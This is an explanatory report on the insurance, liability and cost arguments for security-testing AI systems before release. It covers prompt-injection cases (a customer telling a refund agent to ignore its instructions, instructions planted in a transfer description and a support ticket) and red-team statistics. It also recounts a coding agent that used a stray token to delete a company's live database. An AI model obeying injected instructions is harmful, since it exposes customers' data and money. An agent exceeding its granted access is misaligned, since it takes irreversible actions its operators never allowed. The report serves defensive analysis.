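# Insurance, liability and cost arguments for testing the security of AI systems before release

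## What is the financial argument for testing an AI system's security before release?

Pre-deployment security testing means deliberately attacking an AI system before its release to find ways outsiders could misuse it, make it leak data or make it act without authority. The company pays for specialists' time and computing, and may have to launch later. The financial argument for testing is that a flaw left in the product until a criminal finds it will cost more than the test that would have found it.

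For the same reason, companies have hired people to break into their own networks for decades. AI systems allow a different kind of break-in, one that often requires no programming skill, because they take instructions in ordinary language and cannot reliably distinguish their owner's instructions from anyone else's.

### A refund agent before launch

An online shop might be about to hand its customer service to an AI agent, a system that plans and takes actions with little human oversight. The agent can read account records, change orders and pay refunds. Google published a working example of such an agent in 2026, together with an attack on it. In the attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run a piece of code. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) explains that, on an unprotected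 system, the agent could approve the payment and the code could expose the digital keys to the company's other systems.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions in material the AI system reads, and the system follows them instead of its operator's. The instructions can be in the customer's own message or in something the agent fetches later. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), a case study from the security company Blue41, describes a €0.02 transfer to a bank customer with an instruction in the description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant also read the instruction, which the attacker could use to deliver a convincing phishing message inside the bank's own app.

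A tester would try much more than one oversized refund. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, built a mock shop with realistic rules: refunds above $750 for an item or $1,500 for an order go to a human manager, and goodwill credit stops at $100 per incident. Their attacks on it had six kinds of goal:

- obtaining another customer's personal data
- getting refunds or credits that the rules forbid
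- cancelling orders or closing cases in bulk
- signing in as one customer and acting on another's account
- making the agent send threatening emails to a real customer
- making it state company policies that do not exist

When the researchers simply asked for these things, the agents almost always refused; the worst agent complied 4.2% of the time. The researchers also tried carefully built attacks on the agents. Two agents each completed about 91% of their ordinary tasks, so a buyer comparing them on that work would have seen no difference, but direct attacks, meaning attacks by the customer in the chat, succeeded 1.3% of the time against one and 70.2% against the other. The researchers had tuned the attacks against an OpenAI model, which probably makes other companies' models look more secure than they are, but tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

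Red teaming and performance evaluation are separate purchases. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately and systematically try to make a system fail. A performance evaluation measures how often the system fails under the conditions it will meet in use, with nobody trying to make it fail. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches at a simulated airline service desk. The test used 20 requests that the airline's rules forbid, such as cancelling a ticket that does not qualify, and ran each four times against an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model. A simulated customer who simply asked, as is common in performance evaluations, succeeded in 42.5% of runs. An adversarial customer succeeded in 70%. This was a program that read the rules first, prepared a false story (such as that the airline had cancelled the flight)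 and withheld facts that would have led to a refusal. Given three tries, it had an 83.8% chance of succeeding at least once. Twenty requests are a small sample, but repeat attempts matter in practice because a customer who is refused can open a new chat.

Red teaming can miss failures that happen without an attacker. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, invented a refund policy without being attacked, and the airline had to honour it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) classes that case as a reliability failure, which is what a performance evaluation looks for.

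### Who pays when the agent is tricked

Up to three companies are involved in the shop's agent. The model provider makes the underlying model, the developer builds the customer-service product on it, and the deployer, here the shop, uses the product. One company may fill two or all three of these roles.

The shop's first-party loss is its own costs from an incident: refunds, the investigation, the days without the agent, and letters to customers. Its third-party liability is what it owes to other people who were harmed. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a benchmark of prompt attacks by customers seeking benefits they are not owed, also points to a cost that builds up gradually. One improper exception costs little, but many of them force a company to spend more on monitoring.

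In the spring of 2026, attackers used Instagram's AI-assisted account-recovery tool to get password-reset links for other people's accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which the attacker simply tells the support assistant to link the account to a new email address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says instead that the tool worked as intended, but a bug in separate code meant the new address was never checked against the one on file. The clean-up was the same whichever explanation is right. Meta switched off the tool, cancelled the outstanding links, put the affected accounts through a compulsory security check and began a review of similar recovery systems. The entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) says that the breach affected 20,225 people, began on 17 April and was discovered on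 31 May.

Suppose such a loss consists of $200,000 in costs to the shop and $300,000 in claims from its customers. The developer's contract caps its liability at $60,000, so the shop recovers that amount and is left with $440,000. If the shop's insurance covers the incident above a $50,000 deductible, the insurer pays $390,000 and the shop pays $50,000. If the policy excludes AI, the shop pays the whole $440,000. The model provider may pay nothing because of its own contract with the developer. Customers who never notice the harm or never claim bear their own losses, which don't appear in anyone's accounts.

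Risk moves in a realistic direction in this example. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how suppliers' liability caps push the remaining risk onto deployers and then onto consumers. The insurer's part is less certain, because many policies do not mention AI and insurers have begun to exclude it.

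### The four premises

Spelled out, the case for testing before release rests on four premises.

1. Failures are costly.
2. Testing finds flaws, and somebody then fixes them.
3. Fixing them before release is cheaper than waiting.
4. The party that would pay for the testing bears enough of the loss to want it.

The insurance, liability and cost arguments all depend on expected loss, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by its average cost. A test pays for itself when it reduces the expected loss of whoever buys it by more than the test costs.

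The financial argument for testing depends on what security failures cost, but some publicly reported failures may not have happened. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* examined viral posts claiming that customers had got free programming help from the chain's support bot. A source familiar with the company's internal investigation said it had found no evidence of the exploit, and Chipotle called an earlier, similar story photoshopped. However, users of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus did get past its restrictions, and some claimed to have used the expensive underlying model for free.

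Finding a flaw also does not ensure that it gets fixed. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni planted an instruction in a support ticket on ServiceNow, a platform that many businesses use for such tickets. It directed any AI agent reading the ticket to email out data from another person's ticket, and the agents did so. ServiceNow replied that the system was operating as designed, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. The company warned its customers and updated its documentation, but left the feature on by default. A deployer that learns of such a flaw can change its own settings or stop using the feature, but cannot rewrite the supplier's product.

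A company that is willing to fix a flaw may still block only one form of the attack. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* that Meta had probably blocked the particular tactic used in the Instagram case, but that the many others "cannot be blocked as a class". If that is right, a test that only produces a list of dangerous phrases to filter is worth very little. Lasting repairs tend to be made outside the model. Telling the agent never to refund more than the order's value is unreliable, because an injected instruction can override it. In Google's design, a separate program checks each action against fixed limits before it takes effect, and any code the agent writes runs in a sealed environment with no network access.

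The software around a model also affects how often attacks succeed. When Chen and colleagues moved GPT-5.2 from one agent framework to another, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 58.8% to 38.6% across all the fields they tested, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by only two percentage points. A shop could set a refund limit without commissioning a test, but a test can find a route on which the limit is missing or broken, as the address check was at Instagram.

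In the same case, Meta undertook to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, a repair it would have needed whenever it found the bug. Finding the bug only after release added six weeks of exposure and the entire clean-up. The savings from testing look larger in hindsight, though, because nobody knows in advance which flaws criminals will find. A company that tests thoroughly will pay to remove some flaws that would never have cost it anything.

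The last premise is the easiest to overlook, and the invented shop shows how it can fail. Suppose a test costs $70,000 and is sure to prevent the incident, which would otherwise be certain, saving $500,000. The uninsured shop should buy the test. The insured shop should not, because it has only $50,000 at stake. Neither should the developer, which has $60,000 at stake, unless it has other customers exposed to the same flaw. The insurer has $390,000 at stake and therefore a strong reason to want the test done, but it does not run the system. It can only ask for the test or charge more to those who skip it.

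### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Loss figures support this argument only if testing could have prevented the losses. Some attacks target an AI system, for example by tricking a shop's refund agent or planting an instruction in a support ticket. Others use AI as a tool against something else, for example by cloning a director's voice to get an invoice paid or having a model write phishing emails. Testing the refund agent would not protect the shop's accounts department from the second kind, so a total that includes both overstates what testing could save.

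An attack counts as an attack on AI if its target is an AI system, whatever tools the attacker uses. Chen and colleagues used a purpose-built AI program to attack their mock shop, and those were still attacks on AI. The Bunq case is partly an attack on a person, because the message would have deceived a human customer, but it relied on a flaw in the bank's assistant, which a test found.

Model providers are the main exception. They can test before release whether a model would help criminals, and hold it back or add safeguards if it would. Anthropic at first restricted access to its Mythos models, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on their own, so that defenders had time to patch. Most of the benefit of such caution goes to people who have no contract with the provider, so the financial argument is weaker here, however strong the other reasons for caution may be. Trout and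 colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, so insurance does little to strengthen the argument.

### Who makes the argument

Security companies are the most vocal advocates of the financial argument for testing, and those that sell tests are paid whether or not the tests prevent a loss. Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* urges businesses to red-team their agents "before attackers do" and matches each finding to settings in a protection product the company also sells. Blue41's account of the bank transfer is also marketing, but it describes a specific flaw in enough detail to be useful.

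Researchers supply most of the measurements. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a large public competition to break AI agents, calls for attention to the agents' weaknesses before companies deploy them more widely. Academics gain publications and funding from such work, and some also have a commercial interest in it. Several of Chen's co-authors, for example, are affiliated with Virtue AI, a security company.

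Insurers want fewer claims, and they want to tell careful customers from careless ones before setting a price. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for insurers, a large broker and a start-up that specialises in AI insurance, recommend that insurers conduct or require red teaming. They also hope better information will let insurers sell much more cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, proposes that insurers make adversarial testing a condition of full cover and charge lower premiums to clients who manage their risks well.

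The financial argument also matters to governments, because insurers' conditions could restrain how companies use AI without detailed legislation. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify companies' risk controls, so that insurers no longer have to rely on what their clients tell them. It presents this mainly as a way to speed up the adoption of AI in the United States, arguing that many businesses will avoid activities they cannot insure.

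## What does a security breach cost?

Figures from two studies published in 2026 differ by a factor of about sixty. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, a record and 12% more than a year earlier. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* put the median loss at $83,000. The figures differ because IBM averaged what breached organisations thought an incident had cost them, including lost customers, while Verizon took the middle value from a large set of US insurance claims.

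According to an IBM press release (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM paid for the work and analysed the results. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, got its claims from CyberAcuView, an organisation that large cyber insurers founded to pool their data.

Two other collections help explain the gap. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) uses a commercial database of incidents that became public through breach notices, company filings and lawsuits. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from insurers, nearly all of them American. NetDiligence sells breach-planning tools to insurers and their clients. The company released its next edition in September 2026 (NetDiligence, 2026).

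| Source | Losses studied | Median | Mean | Large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 602 breached organisations worldwide, 2025–26 | – | $4.99 million | very large breaches left out |
| Verizon | 24,873 US insurance claims, 2019–2025 | $83,000 | withheld | 10% above $920,000; 2.5% above $5 million |
| Cyentia Institute | publicly recorded incidents, 2015–2024 | $603,000 | $14 million | 5% above $32 million |
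| NetDiligence, revenue under $2 billion | 8,936 insurance claims, 2020–2024 | – | $264,000 | 4% at $1 million or more |
| NetDiligence, revenue of $2 billion or more | 235 insurance claims, 2020–2024 | – | $10.3 million | 43% at $1 million or more |

### Whose breaches the studies count

Company size accounts for much of the difference. Verizon's median was about $38,000 for companies with revenue under $25 million and $283,000 for those above $250 million. The gap was wider for the worst 2.5% of losses, which started at around $1 million for the small companies and at more than $22 million for the large ones.

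IBM's average of $4.99 million looks unremarkable for a very large company, but it is far too high as an estimate of a smaller company's likely loss. The insurer Chubb's average US claim from companies with revenue of at least $1 billion was about $4.4 million in 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and NetDiligence's average for its largest companies is more than twice that. Chubb's average for US companies with revenue under $100 million was $141,931, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Average Cyber Insurance Losses Increase Despite Fewer Claims* (2026). Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* (2026) reported that another insurer, At-Bay, averaged $221,000 across all its claims. In slides that accompany NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2026), only 66 of the 8,936 claims from smaller companies, fewer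 than 1%, reached $5 million.

A breach can cost a small company less than a large one and still do it more harm. Among the smallest companies in Verizon's data, the worst 2.5% of losses came to more than 7% of a year's revenue. In the two groups of larger companies, the equivalent losses stayed below 2% of revenue.

Geography doesn't explain the gap between the two headline figures. All of Verizon's claims are American, and the US average in IBM's study is $11.5 million, much higher than the global average, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

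Publicity also affects estimates of breach costs, because large losses are more likely to become public than small ones. The Cyentia Institute tested this by comparing two sets of incidents from 2024. The median loss in its usual database was $950,000. The median was $28.5 million, thirty times as much, among incidents picked up by Feedly, a service that monitors news and other online sources. The database's compilers serve insurers, who want to know about losses of all sizes, while journalists mostly write about large ones.

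IBM's sample is skewed in a different way. Each year the researchers recruit a new group of organisations that have had a breach and will talk about it. IBM said in its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) that it believed its sample leaned towards organisations with more mature security or privacy programmes. The researchers also left out very small and very large breaches, keeping those that exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records.

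IBM's samples for individual countries and industries are small. Its figures for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg are based on 34 organisations, according to a regional release (IBM, 2026). Healthcare has had the highest average breach cost of any industry for 13 years, most recently $6.64 million, but it made up only 2% of the 600 organisations in the 2025 edition, or about a dozen. One unusually bad year at one hospital group could substantially change an average based on so few organisations.

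### What goes into the bill

IBM's researchers add up four kinds of cost: finding and investigating the breach; notifying people and regulators; helping victims and dealing with legal claims and fines; and lost business. Lost business includes downtime, damaged reputation and the cost of replacing customers who leave. Interviewees mark their estimates on a number line instead of providing financial accounts, and the researchers extrapolate the value of lost customers.

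NetDiligence leaves out lost customers, missed opportunities and the time a company's own staff spend on the investigation, so its estimates are too low. These costs are the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how many customers would have stayed without the breach.

Insurance figures can understate the cost of a breach, especially for large companies. Verizon added each policyholder's deductible to what the insurer had paid or set aside, and it describes the result as a minimum because policies exclude some costs and cap others. Counting only the insurer's payments would miss much more. In NetDiligence's data, payouts covered 69% of the total cost for smaller companies and only 27% for large ones.

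On the other hand, Verizon's median leaves out claims with no recorded payment, which biases it upward. Of the 69,683 claims in its data, 31,502 had no recorded payment, in many cases because the loss was smaller than the deductible. The losses Verizon did count are probably too low, but many of the smallest losses are missing, so the true median could be above or below $83,000.

Some of the costs that make a breach expensive are uncommon. In Verizon's closed claims, response and recovery costs appeared in almost 70% of cases and made up 29% of the known losses. Business interruption appeared in only about 10% of cases but made up 22% of the losses. Liability to outsiders appeared in 6.4% of claims. The median liability loss was about $22,000, but the top 2.5% exceeded $4.1 million. Verizon expects its data to understate how often liability arises, because a lawsuit can come years after the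 breach and reopen a closed claim.

None of these studies measures the whole cost to society. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 stopped production for five weeks. According to Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), the company went from a profit of £398 million a year earlier to a pre-tax loss of £485 million. The attack affected more than 5,000 organisations and cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. The carmaker's own calculation of what better security was worth would leave out most of that harm.

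### Why averages mislead

Two researchers who agreed on whom to sample and what to count could still get very different averages. Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, which means a few are so large that they dominate the average.

In *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022), Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues examined an earlier version of the database that the Cyentia Institute uses. That version held 132,126 events from 2008 to 2020, but only 4,667 (3.5%) had a loss figure. The median loss was about $108,000 and the mean about $16.8 million, roughly 160 times as much. More than 90% of losses were below the mean. The largest 0.5% of losses, about 23 events, totaled about as much as all the others combined.

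Losses above $1 billion made up 0.17% of the losses in that database, so about 36% of random samples of 600 losses would contain none of them. Including just one would raise a sample's average by at least $1.7 million. The averages in two equally careful studies could differ by that much by chance.

Statisticians describe the problem with a number called the tail index, τ. For large losses, the chance that a loss exceeds some amount *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x*^−τ. If τ is 2, losses ten times as large are a hundred times as rare, and the average stabilizes as data accumulate. If τ is 0.5, losses ten times as large are only about three times as rare. The rare losses contribute more to the total than the common ones, and the average keeps growing as data accumulate. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, explain that the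 distribution has no finite average when τ is below 1. Shevchenko and colleagues cite regression results in which τ may be below 1 for some kinds of incident and company. No company can lose an infinite amount, but in these cases the estimated average depends heavily on the largest loss the analyst allows for.

NetDiligence's average cost for smaller companies rose from $205,000 in the 2024 edition to $264,000 in the 2025 edition, partly because the 2025 edition included claims above $100 million, which earlier editions had excluded. Two of these claims came from ransomware attacks in 2022 on companies with revenue under $700 million. Spread over 8,936 claims, those two add at least $22,000 to the average, more than a third of the rise.

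Trends in averages are suspect too. Chubb's average for large US companies doubled in a year, from about $2.2 million in 2024. At-Bay's average ransomware loss rose by 16% in 2025, to $508,000. Over the same year, the average at Coalition, another insurer, fell by 19% to $262,000, according to Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026). Both insurers had large books of business, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether ransomware became more or less expensive.

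Medians are steadier. Verizon's rose from about $60,000 in 2019 to about $110,000 in 2024, an 80% increase, while prices in general rose about 23%. That is reasonable evidence that the typical insured incident has become more expensive. The Cyentia Institute reports a much steeper rise, from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024, but those figures come from a modelled trend. The same study elsewhere gives a 2024 median of $950,000, so the size of the increase is doubtful.

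Verizon deliberately did not publish an average, arguing that outliers distort averages and that medians give a better picture of a typical breach. In a footnote, Verizon adds that it is withholding the number so that aggregators built on large language models don't pick it up and spread it across social media. It does say in the main text that the average would be in the seven figures, which is at least twelve times the median.

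But the median can't be used to calculate expected loss, which the financial argument for testing depends on. That calculation requires the average cost of an incident. If 99 companies lose $100,000 each and one loses $100 million, the median is $100,000 but the average is about $1.1 million. An insurer that based its premiums for these companies on the median would soon go bankrupt. Anyone estimating expected loss should state how much of the average comes from the few largest losses.

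### The argument over IBM's method

The insurer Chubb opened its 2026 report with IBM's 2025 figure for the average cost of a breach in the United States, more than $10.2 million. Chubb's own average claim from the largest US companies was less than half of that.

Much of the criticism concerns the practice of estimating a breach's cost by multiplying the number of records a company holds by an average cost per record. The Cyentia Institute says its earlier studies conclusively showed that losses do not follow such a formula. Shevchenko and colleagues also found no proportional relationship between losses and the number of records. In one of Chubb's cases, criminals took the health information and social security numbers of more than 4 million people, and Chubb reimbursed $4.7 million, or less than $1.20 a person. IBM's global average in 2025 was $4.4 million for breaches of at most 113,620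 records, or at least $38 a record.

IBM partly agrees with the critics. In its 2025 report, it warns readers not to apply its cost per record to breaches of millions of records, because the study included none that large. Malavasi and colleagues treat the wider question as unsettled. They cite a 2019 Ponemon study that found a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of the number of records and the logarithm of the loss. With such a relationship, bigger breaches cost more in total, but the cost per record can fall as breaches grow.

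The limitations IBM lists are more damaging than the dispute over records. IBM says that nobody can calculate margins of error from the sample because it is not scientific. The researchers did not test whether organisations that declined to take part had different costs. Respondents may have given inaccurate answers, and extrapolation may have introduced bias. IBM says in its defence that using the number line protects confidentiality and gets more people to answer, and that the researchers look for organisations with similar characteristics each year. But without a margin of error, readers cannot tell how much of the 12% rise in 2026 is due to more expensive breaches and how much to a different set of 602 organisations.

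IBM's average is less erratic because it leaves out the largest breaches. But it therefore describes only medium-sized breaches, and in a heavy-tailed distribution the excluded ones may account for most of the total cost.

Comparisons within the sample also need care. In the 2026 edition, breaches that took more than 200 days to identify and contain cost an average of $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. Speed may save money, but complicated breaches probably also take longer and cost more however the victim responds. IBM, which sells security technology, advertises savings of $1.93 million from extensive use of AI and automation. Companies that can afford such tools probably differ from the rest in other ways that affect their losses.

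### How likely is a breach in a given year?

IBM's study includes only organisations that have had a breach, so it does not measure how likely a breach is. Verizon and NetDiligence have the same limitation because they count claims but not the policyholders who made none.

Individual insurers know how many policies they have sold, and Chubb publishes the number of claims per 100 policies. Its US figures between 2020 and 2025 were roughly:

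- 1 to 3 claims a year from companies with revenue under $100 million
- 5 to 13 from companies with revenue between $100 million and $1 billion
- 9 to 26 from companies with revenue of $1 billion or more

These figures only approximate the probability of a breach. One company can make several claims in a year, and some of Chubb's claims are privacy lawsuits over website tracking software that involve no intruder. But a policyholder may never report an incident that costs less than its deductible. Still, the figures clearly increase with company size, so large companies face both more frequent and more expensive incidents.

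The Cyentia Institute gives a much higher estimate, a 9.3% chance that a typical organisation will have a significant incident within a year, up from 2.5% in 2008. The researchers did not know how many organisations exist worldwide, so they divided by the number already in their incident database, which leaves out every organisation with no recorded incident. They call the result an upper-bound estimate and defend it as the cautious choice for risk management, arguing that organisations prone to future incidents have probably had one before.

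The comparison between company sizes is probably more reliable than the 9.3% figure. Companies with revenue above $100 billion were nearly six times as likely to have an incident in a year as those with revenue under $10 million. The gap has narrowed since 2008, as the probability has more than doubled for companies with revenue under $100 million and has fallen for the largest companies, by a third in one part of the study and by half in another.

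Combining figures from different studies can produce very misleading estimates. Multiplying the Cyentia Institute's 9.3% by IBM's $4.99 million gives an expected loss of about $464,000 a year, while Coalition's claims data alone give about $1,560 a year for each policyholder. In 2025, 0.47% of Coalition's policyholders had an email account compromised, at an average cost of $27,000; 0.42% suffered transfer fraud, at $141,000; and 0.32% suffered ransomware, at $262,000. The $1,560 covers only insured losses and about four-fifths of Coalition's claims, but no plausible correction would bring it near $464,000. The higher figure might be about right for a company with revenue in the billions, since nine claims per 100 policies, at Chubb's 2025 average of $4.4 million, come to nearly $400,000 a year.

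Testing an AI system before release could prevent only a small part of these losses. In At-Bay's 2025 claims, attackers got in through remote-access services in 87% of ransomware cases, and 82% of financial fraud started with email. A badly secured AI agent would give attackers another way into a company, and the resulting losses would add to these.

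## What have failures of AI systems cost so far?

Few failures of AI systems have a published cost. The published costs range from a few hundred dollars to a disputed claim for up to $210 million, and the best-known averages come from surveys in which companies estimate their own losses.

### Attacks on companies' own AI systems

In IBM's 2026 study of 602 breached organisations, 21% (about 126) reported an attack on their AI models or applications, up from 13% a year earlier. IBM (2026) counts organisations, although the law firm Baker Donelson describes the figure as 21% of all breaches. Because the study covers only breached organisations, the figure cannot be generalised to all companies.

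The rise from 13% to 21% may not mean that the risk to any one system rose. The samples were not random, although if they had been, the rise would be too large to put down to chance. Companies also had more AI that could be attacked in the second year. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300% in 2025.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives the highest average losses as $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct private training data, and $5.89 million for prompt injection. These averages are unreliable because they probably rest on few cases. Even the most common causes of AI breaches each accounted for 27% of them, or about 34 organisations, and model inversion presumably accounted for fewer.

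The cost may be high because the clean-up takes more than a technical repair. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM's researchers as saying that these attacks "undermine how AI models reason and respond". A company can restore a hacked server from a clean copy, but a fresh copy of a model that leaks its training data will leak it again.

Of the organisations whose AI was attacked, 92% lacked proper access controls, meaning limits on which people and programs could use the models and their data. The figure in the previous edition was 97% (IBM, 2025). Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that only 40% of all the organisations in the 2026 study said they had any access controls. The gap between the two groups suggests that these controls help, although an organisation that has just been attacked is also more likely to judge its own controls inadequate.

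The two most common causes were compromised connections to other software (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Attack rates were similar whether the organisation ran an open-source model or bought one from a supplier. A tester who only typed hostile prompts into the model would miss both causes. A test of the whole product could find them, but so could a simpler review of who and what has access to the system.

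Testing before release could do even less about shadow AI, the tools that employees use without their employer's approval, because a company cannot test a tool it does not know its staff are using. According to Baker Donelson, incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year, and their average cost rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million.

### The other $6 million

IBM also reports that attackers used AI in a quarter of malicious breaches, and that these breaches cost an average of $6 million. Most involved deepfake impersonation or AI-enabled malware, and such breaches can happen to organizations that don't own an AI system.

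The two figures are easy to mix up because IBM publicises both. Its press release gives $6 million for breaches by attackers who used AI, and its page for the full report gives the same number for model inversion. The average for all breaches is $4.99 million, but Security Management wrongly reported it as $6 million.

Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, also reports that incidents in the study cost an average of $5.33 million when they involved AI and $4.70 million when they did not. The average was $6.04 million when attackers used AI and $5.03 million when they did not.

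Neither comparison shows how much an attack on a company's AI adds to the cost of a breach. If 21% of breaches had averaged $5.33 million and the rest $4.70 million, the overall average would be $4.83 million. For the actual average of $4.99 million, "incidents involving AI" would have to make up nearly half the sample, so the category probably includes shadow AI. In the other comparison, both averages ($6.04 million and $5.03 million) are above the overall average, presumably because that comparison leaves out accidental breaches.

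### Incidents with a price attached

Individual cases show more clearly what went wrong and who paid. The table lists five that often appear in arguments about the cost of AI failures.

| Incident | Published sum | What the sum is | Who has borne the cost | Would a security test of the AI have found the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | C$812.02 | award | Air Canada | unlikely, but an accuracy check would |
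| Wolf River Electric and Google's AI Overviews, 2024 | $24.7 million, later $110–210 million | claim, undecided | Wolf River, on its own account | unlikely |
| PocketOS database deletion, 2026 | none | – | PocketOS and its customers | probably, if it covered the agent's permissions |
| Vercel data theft through Context.ai, 2026 | $2 million | thief's asking price | unclear | unlikely, but a test of the supplier's systems might |
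| Arup deepfake fraud | $25.6 million | loss | Arup | no, because Arup's AI did not fail |

Air Canada's loss is the smallest and the best documented. Jake Moffatt booked flights in November 2022 after a grandmother died. The airline's chatbot said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but its message linked to a page that contradicted this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. That total excludes the time the airline spent on months of emails and the legal dispute.

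Moffatt was not attacking the chatbot, and comparing its answers with the airline's published policies would have revealed the fault. The chatbot may not have used AI in the modern sense. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, says the decision leaves this unclear, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

The Wolf River case also concerns a false statement, but the sums are far larger. Wolf River Electric sells and installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024 its staff found that AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, said the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to the complaint in Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), none of the four sources Google cited supported this, and two never mentioned the company.

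Wolf River's estimate of its loss has grown quickly. *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the figures from a January 2026 ruling. A letter served with the complaint in March 2025 put the damage at $24.7 million for 2024 alone. By June the company's estimate was between $110 million and $210 million. The ruling only sent the case back to a state court, and no court has yet decided whether Google owes anything.

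The losses that Wolf River ties to particular customers are much smaller than $210 million. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract, and according to the blog, the specific lost business in the complaint comes to "many hundreds of thousands of dollars". The true loss may be well above that, because a company can lose many customers it never hears from. But the $210 million is one side's opening figure, not an established cost of an AI error.

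Nobody attacked Google's system here either. A performance evaluation that checked summaries about a sample of businesses would probably have revealed this type of error, though not necessarily the one about Wolf River. A working complaints process might have prevented more of the harm. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) reports that Wolf River tried and failed to correct the results with Google's tools before it sued. Its legal complaint, dated six months after the error was discovered, says the statement was still online.

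A court in Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*. Such an injunction awards no damages, but Google must still change its product and pay its lawyers. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* suggests the ruling could expose technology companies to more defamation suits.

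In April 2026, an AI agent deleted data at PocketOS, whose software serves car-rental businesses. The company was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was working in a separate copy of the system meant for trying out changes when a login credential did not match. It searched the company's code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. This erased the live database and its backups in nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

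Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Some later accounts omit the recovery, including Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), which says that the backups were lost. The remaining loss is the outage and the work of dealing with it, which the reports give in hours, not dollars.

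Although there was no attacker, a security test could plausibly have prevented this incident. A tester who checked which credentials the agent could reach would probably have found the token. They might also have noticed that Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, while a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. PocketOS was in the best position to run the test, because neither Anthropic nor Cursor's developer could have known about a stray token in a customer's files.

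Data thefts through AI integrations are harder to classify. Vercel, a cloud platform for web developers, lost data in April 2026 after attackers compromised Context.ai, an outside AI tool that a Vercel employee used. Expert Insights' *Vercel Discloses Supply Chain Breach* (2026) explains that the attackers took over the employee's Google account through an application tied to the tool and moved from there into Vercel's systems. Someone using the name ShinyHunters then offered the data for sale at $2 million, according to The Hacker News (2026). The cost to Vercel and its customers could be much higher or lower than that asking price.

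A larger theft in 2025 used access tokens for Drift, an AI chat application sold by the company Salesloft. The law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* says that intruders got into Salesloft's development platform and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. The intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records. BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations* puts the number of victims at over 700, but the total cost is not known.

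In both thefts, the attackers wanted the access that customers had granted to an AI product, and they got it without tricking a model. Testing the model with hostile prompts would therefore not have revealed the weakness they used. An ordinary penetration test of the supplier's systems might have, but the customers who lost data could not easily have ordered one. They could, however, have limited what the product was allowed to access.

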